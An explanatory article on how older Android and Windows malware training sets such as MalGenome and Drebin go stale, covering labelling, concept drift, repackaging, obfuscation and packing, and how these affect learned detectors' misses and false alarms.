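# Stale malware datasets: how repackaging and obfuscation erode the value of older training data

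## What is a malware training set, and what does it mean for one to go stale?

Malware is software that works against the person whose device runs it. It may steal passwords, send text messages to premium-rate numbers or encrypt files for ransom. Researchers have tried for decades to detect it on Windows with machine learning, and since 2012 on Android, the operating system of most smartphones. Every such detector starts from a malware corpus, a stored collection of software samples used to train or test the detector. Each sample is labelled as malicious or as harmless software, which researchers call goodware. A corpus does not change after it is built, but malware authors and ordinary developers keep writing new software, so the corpus gradually becomes less like the software on people's phones.

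### Signatures and learned detection

The older way to catch malware is with a signature, a fixed pattern or file fingerprint that a scanner uses to recognise a known sample. An analyst finds a pattern specific to a malicious file, and the antivirus company sends it to its customers. Raff and Nicholas (2020), in *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, point out that a signature matches only the malware the analyst had when writing it, and that writing one can take a lot of work. Analysts don't write signatures for files that appear only once, and the survey cites a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications were unique to a single machine.

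Signatures also arrive late. In *Dissecting Android Malware* (2012), Zhou and Jiang reported running four mobile antivirus apps on 1,260 malicious Android samples in November 2011. The best app detected 79.6% of them and the worst 20.2%. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues later compared ten scanners in *Drebin* (2014). One scanner detected 48.5% of a larger, newer collection but 94.7% of Zhou and Jiang's samples, which had been public for longer, so antivirus companies had had more time to add signatures for them.

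A learned detector can score a file that no analyst has seen, because it does not need an exact match. It describes each program by its features, which are properties such as the permissions an app requests, and training on the corpus determines how strongly each feature points to malware. This is attractive because of the volume of new apps. *DRMD* (2025) compares an estimate of up to 10,000 apps submitted to Google's Play Store each day with an average company's capacity to review about 80 samples a day manually.

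### From an app to a row of ones and zeros

An Android app comes as a single package file, the APK. It contains a manifest, which declares what the app needs from the phone and which components it has, and dex code, which is the compiled program. Drebin, a detector built by Arp and colleagues, reads both without running the app. Properties obtained this way are called static features. Dynamic features come from running the app, usually inside a virtual machine, and recording its behaviour. Static features are much more common, largely because extracting them takes little computation. Drebin needed ten seconds on average to analyse an app on a phone of its day. In *The Illusion of Success*, Tegegn and Rubin (2026) reviewed 158 learned detectors for Android and found that 82% used static features, 9% used dynamic features and 9% used both.

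Drebin gathers eight kinds of feature, all stored as text strings. The table gives one string of each kind for an invented wallpaper app that secretly sends text messages to a premium-rate number. Each string is marked 1 if the app contains it and 0 if it does not. The weights are also invented.

| Kind of feature | Example | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware the app requests | telephony | 1 | +0.5 |
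| Permissions it requests | SEND_SMS | 1 | +0.8 |
| Names of its components | a service name seen in earlier malware | 0 | +0.9 |
| System messages it listens for | "the phone has started" | 1 | +0.3 |
| Calls to permission-protected functions | sendTextMessage() | 1 | +0.5 |
| Permissions its code really uses | SEND_SMS | 1 | +0.2 |
| Calls to functions common in malware | getSubscriberId() | 0 | +0.5 |
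| Network addresses in the code | a popular picture server | 1 | −0.6 |

The app is now represented by the vector (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1). In the real system, the vector had about 545,000 positions, one for each distinct string in the collection, and nearly all of them were 0 for any given app.

To find the weights, Arp and colleagues used a linear support vector machine. This method treats each app as a point in space and looks for the flat boundary that separates malware from goodware with the widest possible margin. The boundary comes down to one weight *w* per string, and the score of an app *x* is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains:

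f(x) = Σ w_s, over all strings s in x

The detector flags the app if f(x) exceeds a chosen threshold. The wallpaper app scores 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.7, so the detector would flag it at a threshold of 1.0.

The same sum shows why an old training set can miss new malware. Suppose the next version of the wallpaper app steals banking passwords and no longer sends texts. Four of the ones turn to zeros, the score drops to −0.3, and the app passes as harmless. Any new strings in the app don't raise the score, because a string that never occurred in the training data has no weight. Some of Drebin's weights depended from the start on details that could easily change. For the GoldDream malware family, the second most telling feature was the address of one server, which is useful only as long as the malware keeps using that server.

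### Families and labels

GoldDream is a malware family, a group of samples that share malicious code and, usually, authors. A family's name is a loose guide to what its samples do. In *Deep Ground Truth Analysis of Current Android Malware*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2017) note that a name may refer to the malware's writer, campaign or main activity. They had to divide their 71 families into 135 varieties by behaviour.

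Families matter because a detector that has seen a few members can often recognise the rest. Arp and colleagues tested this with the 20 largest families in their collection. When they removed one family at a time from the training data, Drebin had difficulty detecting it. When they put back just ten samples, average detection rose by more than 25 percent, and three families became perfectly detectable. They attribute this to members of a family often being the same malicious code inside slightly different apps. A corpus can therefore cover a family with very few samples, but an old corpus has none from families that appeared after its closing date.

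Somebody also has to decide which samples are malicious. An expert can need around ten hours to characterise one malicious Windows program, according to work that Raff and Nicholas cite, so labelling a large corpus by hand is impractical. Researchers instead use VirusTotal, a website that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products. It uses more than 70 scanners and blocklisting services, according to its *How it works* page, and displays each engine's own label for a file.

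The engines often disagree, so researchers set a detection threshold, the number of engines that must flag a sample before they label it malware, but they have not agreed on a value. Arp and colleagues required two of ten chosen scanners. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, required four of all the engines for malware and zero for goodware. They discarded apps flagged by one to three engines, about 9% of their source. Zhu, Shi and colleagues, in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), surveyed 115 papers, in 50 of which one engine's flag was enough. They also rescanned 14,423 Windows files every day for over a year and found that engines often changed their verdicts and reversed more than half of these changes the next day. Yet 104 of the 115 papers had collected their labels only once.

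Family names also need a vote. Wei and colleagues strip generic words such as "Trojan" from the engines' labels and count the names that remain. In their example, six of ten engines used the name Bankun and two used Wroba. They chose Bankun because more than half the engines used it and its count was over twice that of the next most common name. This method gave a family name to only 24,650 of the 52,520 apps that at least half the engines had flagged.

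### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 apps, 100 of them malware, and a detector produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (100) | 60 | 40 |
| Goodware (900) | 20 | 880 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 60 of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of malware that the detector catches, here 60 of 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low whenever either is low. Here it is 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. Accuracy is a poor guide in this case because a program that never raised an alarm would still classify 90% of the apps correctly. This detector classifies 94% correctly but misses 40% of the malware.

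Drebin detected 94% of malicious apps, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. Because the collection had about 22 harmless apps for every malicious one, about one alarm in five was false. Arp and colleagues split the apps at random, trained on two thirds and tested on the remaining third, and repeated this ten times. Both parts came from the same 27 months, so the result is good evidence that the method works on malware from the same period but no evidence that it works on later malware.

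### Concept drift and staleness

Concept drift is change over time in the data a model meets, or in how features relate to the correct label. Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025), in *ADAPT*, distinguish three forms of it:

- The features change, written p(x). Thousands of apps adopt a new advertising library, say, and its function calls turn up everywhere.
- The class shares change, written p(y). Malware goes from a tenth of new apps to a twentieth.
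- The relation between features and label changes, written p(y|x). A pair of permissions that only malware used to request becomes normal in banking apps.

In a finite set of samples these are hard to tell apart, so security researchers usually call all of them concept drift.

Goodware drifts too. Raff and Nicholas list the ordinary causes on Windows: the system's programming interface changes, compilers generate different code, and libraries go out of fashion. They add that malware drifts faster because malware writers modify their code to avoid detection. Alam and colleagues measured the statistical distance between the training data and each later month in two Android datasets. The distance grew over the first year, both for the features and for their relation to the labels. Their models were also less confident about malware than about goodware, which they take as a sign that drift mainly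 affects malware. *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark covering 12 years of Android apps, reports shifts in malware behaviour, in harmless apps and in the mix of families, along with weaker detection.

Staleness is a dataset's loss of value as the software it describes ceases to resemble current software. The files themselves do not change. The loss depends on the dataset's purpose, since a collection from 2011 is still a good record of 2011, and it is rarely total. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) report hearing from industrial partners that malware still circulates years after it first appeared.

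A stale dataset is easy to confuse with a badly built one, because both produce detectors that perform poorly in use. Raff and Nicholas describe a common error that makes a dataset defective from the start. Many researchers took their goodware from a fresh installation of Microsoft Windows, and their models learned to detect the words "Microsoft Windows" and to classify nearly everything else as malware. In a subtler case, Chow and colleagues ran five detectors on two respected Android datasets, both restricted to the years 2014–2018, and all five scored consistently higher on one than on the other. Age cannot explain the difference. The makers had used different kinds of date stamp, taken their apps from different markets and set different detection thresholds, 15 engines for one and 4 for the other.

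Better sampling or labelling can repair a badly built dataset without newer apps, but a stale dataset needs newer apps even if it was built carefully. Many old collections have both problems, in which case a poor score on current malware does not show how much of the loss is due to age.

### MalGenome and Drebin

MalGenome, short for the Android Malware Genome Project, is one of two old collections that appear throughout the literature. Zhou and Jiang gathered its 1,260 samples, from 49 families, over more than a year. The collection begins with FakePlayer, the first known Android malware, in August 2010 and ends in October 2011. Two families make up over half of the samples, DroidKungFu with 37.5% and AnserverBot with 14.8%. The collection also reflects the malware of its time, with 45.3% of samples belonging to families that could send texts or place calls without the user's knowledge,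 often to premium-rate numbers.

The Drebin dataset, which shares its name with the detector, holds 5,560 malicious apps from 179 families, collected between August 2010 and October 2012. Arp and colleagues used these alongside 123,453 harmless apps in their experiments. Most of the apps they initially collected came from Google's store, and many came from Chinese markets. The dataset includes every MalGenome sample, so the two collections are not independent tests of a detector. Later researchers also found many duplicates in Drebin.

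Neither set was meant to last a decade. Arp and colleagues wrote that their detector depended on representative malicious and benign samples, and they recommended frequent retraining. Researchers kept using the old data mainly because it was available. When Zhou and Jiang's university announced MalGenome, Jiang complained of "the lack of timely access to related samples" (NC State, 2012). Five years later, Wei and colleagues still called it the only well-labelled and widely studied set that had been easy to obtain, although its makers had stopped sharing it in December 2015. Wei and colleagues compared it with newer samples and found that it lacked most of the threats in them.

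Drebin was even easier to get. The Drebin project gives the malware free to researchers who write in and identify themselves, and its page lists 157 institutions that have received it. Each paper that used the samples gave later researchers another result to compare with. The survey *Feature-Centric Approaches to Android Malware Analysis* (2025) counts 39 papers that use Drebin and 12 that use MalGenome. More than a third of the detectors in Tegegn and Rubin's review relied on Drebin.

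The alternatives require more money or more work. A small research group may not be able to afford a VirusTotal subscription, as Raff and Nicholas note. AndroZoo, a public repository, has over 24 million Android apps, but its users must choose and label their own sample, and Kan and colleagues estimated that extracting Drebin's features from all of it would take their three servers almost three years. Tegegn and Rubin nevertheless sampled from AndroZoo and a second repository, VirusShare, for their experiments. They deliberately left out Drebin and MalGenome because those datasets were too old, too small and known to contain biases.

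## How do malware authors repackage and disguise apps, and how common is it?

Most of the malware in MalGenome was made by repackaging, which means adding code to a copy of an existing app and distributing the result as a new app. Researchers call the original app the carrier and the added malicious code the rider. Repackaging saves malware authors work, because they do not have to write an app that people want and can put the same rider into many carriers. Zhou and Jiang found riders in paid apps, popular games, utilities and pornographic apps. One was in a copy of the security tool that Google had released to remove DroidDream, an earlier piece of Android malware, from infected phones.

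### What changes in the file and what stays the same

To repackage an app, malware authors add malicious code and any permissions it needs that the app did not already request. Most of the app's original code, pictures and text stay the same. Li, Bissyandé and Klein (2018), in *Rebooting Research on Detecting Repackaged Android Apps*, therefore treat two apps as a repackaged pair if they share at least 80% of their code and different developers signed them. Their definition also includes copies without malware, such as those plagiarists make to collect the advertising income from somebody else's app.

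A repackaged app also needs a new signature. Every Android app carries a digital signature, which its developer makes with a private key. Anyone who alters the app without that key must sign the copy with a different one, which is called re-signing. Re-signing alone changes the signature and the certificate that identifies the signer, but not the app's code, images or behaviour. The package name, an identifier such as com.example.wallpaper that Android uses to tell apps apart, can also stay the same.

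Packing compresses or encrypts a program's code and adds a small wrapper that restores the code when the program runs. Someone who opens the file without running it finds the wrapper and a block of unreadable data, but the app works as before on the phone. The manifest has to stay readable because Android gets the app's permissions from it at installation.

Obfuscation rewrites code so that it behaves the same but is harder to read or match. Dong, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques*, describe several forms:

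- Renaming replaces meaningful names in the code with meaningless ones, so that a component called "Account" becomes "a".
- String encryption turns readable text, such as a web address, into gibberish that the program decodes when it needs it.
- Reflection, a standard feature of the Java language, lets a program look up a function by name while it is running, so the call does not appear in the code in its usual form.

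Obfuscation can also reorder instructions or add ones that do nothing. It changes the code's names, strings and layout without changing the results of running it. Dong and colleagues use a broad definition of obfuscation that includes packing, while other researchers measure the two separately. Readers therefore need to know which changes a study looked for to interpret its percentage of "obfuscated apps".

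### Fingerprints and shared features

The simplest signature a scanner can use is a fingerprint of the whole file. A mathematical function turns the file's bytes into a short string of characters, and the scanner checks whether that string is on its list of known malware. Changing a single byte produces an unrelated string, so the scanner can recognise an identical file but not a nearly identical one. Li and colleagues point out that re-signing an app is enough to change its fingerprint, even if nobody has touched the code.

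Harmless apps also acquire new fingerprints easily. *Beyond Google Play* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared apps from Google's store and 16 Chinese stores, and found 546,703 apps with matching package names, versions and developers but different fingerprints. One version of a music player had 14 different fingerprints. All the copies had the same program code and differed only in a small file recording which store the app came from.

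Researchers can compare features instead of fingerprints, but repackaging complicates this as well. Suppose a rider has 12 features, and its author puts it into a puzzle game with 200 features and a torch app with 200 different ones. Each of the two samples now has 212 features. Together they have 200 + 200 + 12 = 412 distinct features, and they share only the rider's:

12 / 412 ≈ 0.029, or about 3%

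The altered game and the original game, however, share 200 of 212 features, or about 94%. Overall, the malicious game resembles the harmless game more than it resembles the malicious torch app, although a detector that gives enough weight to the other 12 features could still catch both malicious apps.

Real families can look much like this. Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini (2018), in *Eight Years of Rider Measurement in the Android Malware Ecosystem*, examined 30 samples of Simplocker, one of the first Android families confirmed to encrypt victims' files for ransom. They found 35,825 distinct methods, the small units that make up a program's code. Only 1,166 of these, again about 3%, were present in at least 28 of the samples.

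### Hirudo, a case from October 2026

Criminals normally repackage an app to install malware. Hirudo, a banking trojan, also uses altered apps once it is on the phone. According to *Hirudo*, a report of 14 October 2026 by the security company ThreatFabric, the trojan arrives with working shopping or video apps and then tries to replace the victim's banking app with a copy whose security checks no longer work. ThreatFabric found such copies of eight Indonesian banking apps from seven banks. The copies keep the genuine app's package name and version number, and in the one ThreatFabric describes taking apart, the bank's own code was almost unchanged.

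The altered app has a different signature because the criminals do not have the banks' signing keys. Android will not install it as an update to the genuine app, so the attack works only if the genuine app is removed first, and the victim can interrupt the removal. Most of the altered app's features would match a legitimate banking app's, but checking who signed it would still show that it is not genuine.

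### Legitimate reasons to pack and obfuscate

Legitimate developers also pack and obfuscate their apps to make them harder to copy, and therefore harder to repackage, so neither technique is by itself a sign of malware. In *A Large Scale Investigation of Obfuscation Use in Google Play*, Wermke, Reaves and colleagues (2018) surveyed 308 developers, 101 of whom explained why they had used obfuscation. Sixty-three wanted to protect their intellectual property, 18 wanted the code optimisation that the same software performs, 14 used it because it came with their development tools, and seven had to follow an employer's or customer's policy. One participant reported that other people had already changed the advertising code in the developer's app and published it under a different name.

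Many developers who want to obfuscate their apps do not succeed. Wermke and colleagues gave 70 developers a realistic app to protect, and 78% failed to do so correctly. Other developers have little choice about protecting their apps. Wang and colleagues report that one large Chinese store requires developers to process their apps with the store's own protection software before it will accept them. An app in that store can therefore differ from the same developer's version elsewhere, even though the developer has not changed how it works.

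Packing is especially common in China. Asghari and Zhao (2025), in *To Unpack or Not to Unpack*, examined 7,913 apps from Chinese stores and 4,428 from elsewhere. Commercial services had packed nearly half of the Chinese apps but a much smaller share of the others. These services sell protection against tampering and theft, and some have a free tier. Asghari and Zhao add that otherwise legitimate developers can also use packing to hide things from users, so it does not prove that an app is harmless.

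### How much malware is repackaged?

Zhou and Jiang examined their 1,260 samples by hand and judged 1,083 of them, or 86.0%, to be repackaged. When a sample had the same package name as a free app in Google's store, they downloaded that app and compared the two. When they could not get the original, they took the sample apart and counted it as repackaged if they decided the malicious code was not a natural part of what the app did.

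The 86% share is so high partly because some of the repackaged families were very large. Of the 49 families, 25 used repackaging and 25 used standalone apps, with GoldDream doing both. Most of the standalone families were spyware from the start. Without DroidKungFu and AnserverBot, which make up over half of the collection, the repackaged share of the remaining 600 samples could be as low as 70%. The 86% figure therefore describes MalGenome well but is only a rough guide to malware in general, even for 2010 and 2011.

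Wang and colleagues obtained a much lower figure from a later and larger collection. In August 2017 they gathered listings for more than six million apps, along with about 4.5 million app files, and labelled as malware any app that at least ten antivirus engines flagged. They then searched for copies automatically. Two apps with the same package name but different signers counted as clones. To find copies with new package names, they turned each app into a list of more than 45,000 numbers describing its use of Android functions and data, and measured the distance between each pair of lists:

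distance(A, B) = Σ |Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / Σ (Aᵢ + Bᵢ)

The distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. Pairs with different signers and a distance of at most 0.05 then had to pass a second check by sharing more than 85% of their code segments. The search left out third-party libraries, since two unrelated apps can look alike just because they use the same ones.

In the invented example, where every feature is either present or absent, the distance between the altered puzzle game and its original would be 12 / (212 + 200) ≈ 0.03, so the pair would pass the first check. The distance between the two samples with the same rider would be 400 / (212 + 212) ≈ 0.94. The search therefore identifies a repackaged app by its carrier, and only works if there is another copy of that carrier to compare with.

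By this method, 38.3% of the malware was repackaged. Wang and colleagues conclude that repackaging is no longer the main way malware spreads, and that the 86% figure came from a collection too old and too small to describe the malware of their day. They are probably right that MalGenome had become unrepresentative, but the fall from 86% to 38.3% may partly reflect differences in how the two studies counted, not just a change in what malware authors do. An automatic search misses a repackaged app if the original is not in the collection, a problem that Li and colleagues stress, whereas Zhou and Jiang could recognise one without having the original. Obfuscation also hides copies from most methods that compare code.

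The meaning of "malware" had also shifted. In Google's store, 29% of the malware that Wang and colleagues found belonged to the Airpush family and 15% to Revmob, which shares its name with an advertising library. If a developer puts an intrusive advertising library into an original app, antivirus engines may flag the app even though it isn't repackaged. The more such apps a collection contains, the lower its share of repackaged malware will be.

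Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini estimate that standalone malware makes up between 1.36% and 13% of samples, and the same problem affects their estimate in the opposite direction. If everything else were repackaged, repackaged malware would make up at least 87% of samples, for a period that overlaps with the one Wang and colleagues covered. The lower estimate comes from about 17,000 samples in families too small for their analysis, and the upper one from about 200,000 samples with no family name. Both rest on assumptions about samples the researchers did not inspect, and they call the figures approximations.

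More importantly, Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini inferred repackaging when the members of a family shared some code and differed in the rest, without looking for the original apps. One advertising library used in a thousand developers' own apps would produce the same pattern. This is plausible because two of their largest families, Airpush and Kuguo, had about 100,000 samples each, and Kuguo is also the name of an advertising network. Dong and colleagues checked some of their own malware samples by hand and found apps that were harmless apart from a suspicious library, usually an advertising one. The 87% is therefore better evidence that most malware samples share a component with many others than that their makers copied other people's apps.

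Recent evidence shows that repackaging continues, but not how common it is. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) reports signs of it among 8,421 samples of stalkerware, which people install on someone else's phone to spy on them. Those samples date from 2022 or earlier, and Hirudo is a single campaign. The 38.3% figure describes app stores in August 2017, so it is now nine years old, older than MalGenome was (about seven years) when Wang and colleagues called it outdated.

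### Separating riders from carriers

Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini mainly wanted to find out how riders had changed between 2010 and 2017, which meant separating riders from carriers in far too many apps to inspect by hand. They took their samples from AndroZoo in April 2017 and sorted them into families by reconciling the labels of 63 antivirus vendors. After dropping families with fewer than seven samples, they had 1,282,022 samples in 1,226 families.

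They assumed that the members of a family contain the same rider in different carriers, so that the code they have in common should be the rider. In the invented example, comparing the altered game with the altered torch app leaves exactly the rider's 12 features. Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini did the same with methods:

1. They split every app into its methods, including those in any further apps or program files hidden inside it.
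2. They gave each method a fingerprint based on its structure, meaning which blocks of instructions can follow which, and on the Android functions it calls. This fingerprint does not depend on the method's name or on the rest of the app.
3. They kept a method as part of the rider if it was present in at least 90% of the family's samples. They did not require 100% because antivirus labels sometimes put a sample in the wrong family.

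The dataset contained 155.7 million methods, of which about 1.3 million, or less than 1%, were classified as rider code. In 25 small families, nearly all the code was common to every sample. The researchers excluded these families because they could not tell from the comparison whether the samples were standalone malware or copies of a single carrier.

If most of a family's carriers happen to contain the same popular library, the method counts that library as part of the rider. Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini kept the threshold high to limit this, but they did not remove well-known libraries because malware uses them too. Simplocker, for instance, relied on one of Google's. The method also cannot find a rider that is not in the file. Zhou and Jiang had already found four families whose apps obtained their malicious part later, through what looked like an update.

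Even so, the results show how quickly an old collection can become misleading. At the peak, around 2013, about 40% of active families had riders that could send text messages, the basis of the premium-rate fraud common in MalGenome. By late 2016, about 10% did. Over the same years, riders increasingly used native code, which runs directly on the phone's processor and is outside the dex code that Drebin reads. By 2017, about 80% of active families could load native code.

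### Is malware more obfuscated than goodware?

Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini also report that over 90% of riders were capable of advanced obfuscation, whereas Wermke and colleagues, whom they cite for contrast, found that under 25% of apps in Google Play were obfuscated. Although the two percentages measure different things, they suggest that malware authors were far ahead of ordinary developers in obfuscation.

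The 90% is the share of families active in 2017 whose riders called cryptographic functions. A rider may use these functions to encrypt or decrypt its own code, but ransomware also uses them to encrypt the victim's files, as Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini acknowledge. The figure also comes from comparing only samples seen in the same quarter. When they compared a family's samples from all eight years, only 18% of families had cryptographic calls in common, and these families contained 6% of the samples.

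The figure of under 25% is the share of individual apps with renamed code. Wermke and colleagues examined 1,762,868 free apps and found renaming in the developer's own main code in 24.92% of them. The share was 64.51% when they included third-party libraries. They did not look for packing or encrypted strings. An app that called cryptographic functions to protect a password but kept all its original names would count as obfuscated under a standard based on cryptographic calls, but not under one based on renaming.

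A fairer comparison applies the same tests to malware and goodware. Dong and colleagues did this with 26,614 apps from Google Play, 65,666 from six Chinese stores and 22,280 malware samples, all collected in 2016 and 2017. Their results differ by technique:

- Renaming was present in 63.5% of the malware, slightly less than in the apps from Chinese stores.
- String encryption was more common in malware, and almost no harmless apps used it.
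- Reflection was about equally common in malware and harmless apps, which often use it to stay compatible with older versions of Android.
- Packing was more common in malware and in Chinese stores than in Google Play.

Whether malware was more obfuscated than goodware depended on the technique and on where the goodware came from. Dong and colleagues give two reasons why over a third of the malware had no renaming: some malware writers were beginners, and some of the "malware" samples were ordinary apps that antivirus engines had flagged because of a library.

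Obfuscation in Google Play has become more common since then. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) trained a classifier to recognise obfuscated apps from their names, strings and instructions, and ran it on 548,967 apps last updated between 2016 and 2023. It classified 56.25% of them as obfuscated. The table compares this with the earlier figures.

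| Study | What the researchers examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wermke and colleagues | Free Google Play apps | Renaming in the developer's main code | 24.92% |
| Wermke and colleagues | The same apps | Renaming anywhere, including libraries | 64.51% |
| Niroshan and colleagues | Google Play apps, 2016–2023 | Apps that a classifier judged obfuscated | 56.25% |
| Dong and colleagues | Malware, 2016–2017 | Renaming, with common libraries removed | 63.5% |
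| Suarez-Tangil and Stringhini | Malware families active in 2017 | Riders that call cryptographic functions | about 90% |

For Google Play alone, the share ranges from a quarter to almost two thirds, depending mainly on whether libraries are counted. Niroshan and colleagues' classifier was only 87% to 92% accurate on apps unlike those it was trained on. The trend in their data is more informative than the level because they used the same classifier throughout. The share was between 50% and 55% from 2016 to 2018 and reached about 66% in 2023.

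Among the 1,000 most popular apps, the share that were obfuscated was already about 93% in 2018 and hardly changed afterward. The growth came from apps outside the top 30,000, where the share rose from 53% to 62%. A corpus whose goodware dates from 2016 therefore contains too few obfuscated harmless apps to represent 2023, particularly if its makers sampled well beyond the most popular apps.

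## What do packing and obfuscation do to a trained detector?

A detector trained on an old corpus can miss packed or obfuscated malware because the features it relied on are no longer visible in the file. It can also flag harmless packed software because most of the packed files in its training data were malicious, so it learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. Researchers have produced both errors in controlled experiments, and the training data largely determined which was more common.

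### How each error arises

The invented wallpaper app scored 1.7 against a threshold of 1.0. Suppose its author encrypts the text in the code and calls functions by reflection. The app still sends text messages, but Drebin no longer finds the call to sendTextMessage() (+0.5), the evidence that the code uses the SEND_SMS permission (+0.2) or the address of the picture server (−0.6). The three features from the manifest remain, and the score is 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.6. Drebin still flags the app, partly because the obfuscation also hid a feature that had counted in the app's favour. A detector that read only the code would find none of the features in the table, so it would give the app a score of 0 and miss the malware.

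False alarms arise differently. Packing leaves traces of its own, such as long stretches of random-looking data and a very short list of system functions that the program uses. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 malicious programs, 750 of them packed, and 1,000 harmless ones, 100 of them packed. Of the 850 packed programs, 750 are malicious:

750 / (750 + 100) ≈ 88%

A learning algorithm will therefore give the traces of packing a high weight. If ordinary developers later take up packing and half of all harmless programs are packed, the share drops:

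750 / (750 + 500) = 60%

The old weight is too high, so the detector raises more false alarms even though the malware has not changed. The numbers are invented, but the later ones are realistic. In *When Malware is Packin’ Heat*, Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues (2020) examined Windows files that a security company had collected from its customers between 2015 and 2018. About 75% of the malicious files and up to 50% of the harmless ones were packed.

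### Packed copies of known files

The most direct test is to pack files with known labels and scan them again. Fleshman, Raff and colleagues did this in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018), using UPX, a popular free packer, on about 80,000 Windows files, almost evenly divided between malware and goodware.

They tested two models of their own, both trained on about two million other files. One looks for short byte sequences called n-grams, and the other, MalConv, is a neural network that processes the whole file. They also tested four commercial antivirus products, whose licences forbade naming them.

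| Detector | Malware detected, original | Malware detected, packed | Goodware flagged, original | Goodware flagged, packed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-gram model | 98.7% | 95.0% | 7.9% | 25.2% |
| MalConv | 97.2% | 92.2% | 9.3% | 31.9% |
| Antivirus 1 | 99.5% | 60.8% | 5.7% | 3.0% |
| Antivirus 2 | 64.9% | 56.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Antivirus 3 | 80.5% | 57.6% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| Antivirus 4 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% |

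Packing roughly tripled the learned models' false alarms (from 7.9% to 25.2% of goodware for the n-gram model) but raised the share of malware they missed by only four or five percentage points. Fleshman and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which most packed files were malicious. Three of the antivirus products instead missed much more malware, probably because packing hid the patterns their signatures matched. The fourth did slightly better on packed malware, which suggests it can unpack UPX files before scanning.

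Fleshman and colleagues made up to ten small, random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files without affecting what the files did. Depending on the antivirus product, between 130 and 783 of the files then escaped detection, but only 3 escaped the n-gram model and 20 escaped MalConv. Changing a file's fingerprint alone therefore does little to help it escape a learned detector, even an old one.

In the other test, which resembled repackaging, Fleshman and colleagues used an automated tool to hide a piece of malicious code in 13,560 harmless programs. The two models flagged hardly any more of these programs than they had before. But when the team trained a new n-gram model to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, it was right 97.6% of the time. The tool had left detectable traces, which the original models missed because their training data had too few examples. However, the new model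 had learned to recognise only one tool, and might do no better than the original models with another.

### Packing as a sign of malware

Aghakhani and colleagues studied the false alarms in more detail. They assembled 50,724 Windows programs, most of them seen in 2017: 33,681 packed malicious programs, 12,647 packed harmless ones and 4,396 unpacked harmless ones. They ran the programs to find out which were packed, because tools that look for known packers miss many packed programs. They then packed the same programs with nine available packers and one they wrote, which produced 341,444 more files. Their main detector was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used about 56,500 static features.

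Aghakhani and colleagues first trained a detector the way many earlier researchers had, with packed malware and unpacked goodware, 3,956 programs of each. It wrongly flagged 2.6% of new harmless programs that were unpacked and 23.4% of those that were packed. A test set without packed goodware would not have revealed the problem. Such gaps were common in the 30 earlier papers on static detection that they reviewed, of which ten did not mention packing or obfuscation and another ten worked only with unpacked programs.

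A detector can also learn to associate particular packers with malware. In another experiment, four packers appeared only on harmless training programs and the other five only on malicious ones. The researchers then swapped the two groups of packers for the test. Random guessing would have been right half the time, but the detector's accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how the researchers had divided the packers. It had learned almost nothing except which packers went with which label. This is an extreme case, but real data can have a milder version of the same problem. In the researchers' original collection, 13 packers appeared only on malicious programs.

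When the researchers raised the packed share of the training goodware from none to all, using programs they had packed themselves, the false alarm rate on packed goodware fell from 99.8% to 16.0%. But the detector then had no examples of unpacked goodware, and in a parallel experiment with the original collection, the false alarm rate on unpacked programs rose from 3.2% to 16.2%. A corpus therefore needs both kinds of goodware, and the right packed share may change within a few years.

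The same bias can get into the labels. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, a commercial product that software companies use to protect their code, and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them. At a detection threshold of four engines, or even ten, a corpus would label these harmless programs as malware, and a detector trained on it would learn the engines' mistake. The error is probably less common for real commercial software, since packed copies of Windows' own components are unusual. Still, researchers cannot fix the bias just by downloading more packed files and labelling them in the usual way.

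### What static Windows detectors rely on

False alarms show that a detector has learned something wrong, but not what. To find out, Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used TRUSTEE, a tool that approximates a complicated model with a small decision tree, which is a readable series of yes-or-no questions about features. They trained a neural network on six mixes of about 8,800 programs. Half of every mix was packed malware, and the harmless half ranged from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. They repeated the training five times for each mix, then looked up the most important features in the files.

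When all the harmless programs were unpacked, the model's most important feature was usually the string "QQSV", which is a common sequence of four compiler-generated machine instructions read as text. The string appeared in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless programs but in fewer than 400 of the 4,396 malicious ones, because packing had hidden most of the malware's instructions. The model was therefore mainly separating programs by whether their ordinary compiled code was visible.

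As Mohammed and Zhang replaced unpacked goodware with packed goodware, this shortcut stopped working and the model began relying on fragments of the digital certificates that identify a program's publisher. When four fifths of the goodware was packed, one such fragment appeared in 2,448 of 3,517 packed goodware programs and 233 of 4,396 malicious ones. Certificates remained the main clue even when every program was packed. Across the experiments, 85% to 90% of the important features were unrelated to malicious behaviour, and a second type of model used mostly the same features.

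A certificate is a reasonable clue, since a known publisher is less likely to distribute malware. But it doesn't show what the program does, and a detector that depends on it will be more likely to flag programs from small developers who don't sign their work. Certificates would also become less useful as a clue if more malware were signed, even if the malicious code stayed the same.

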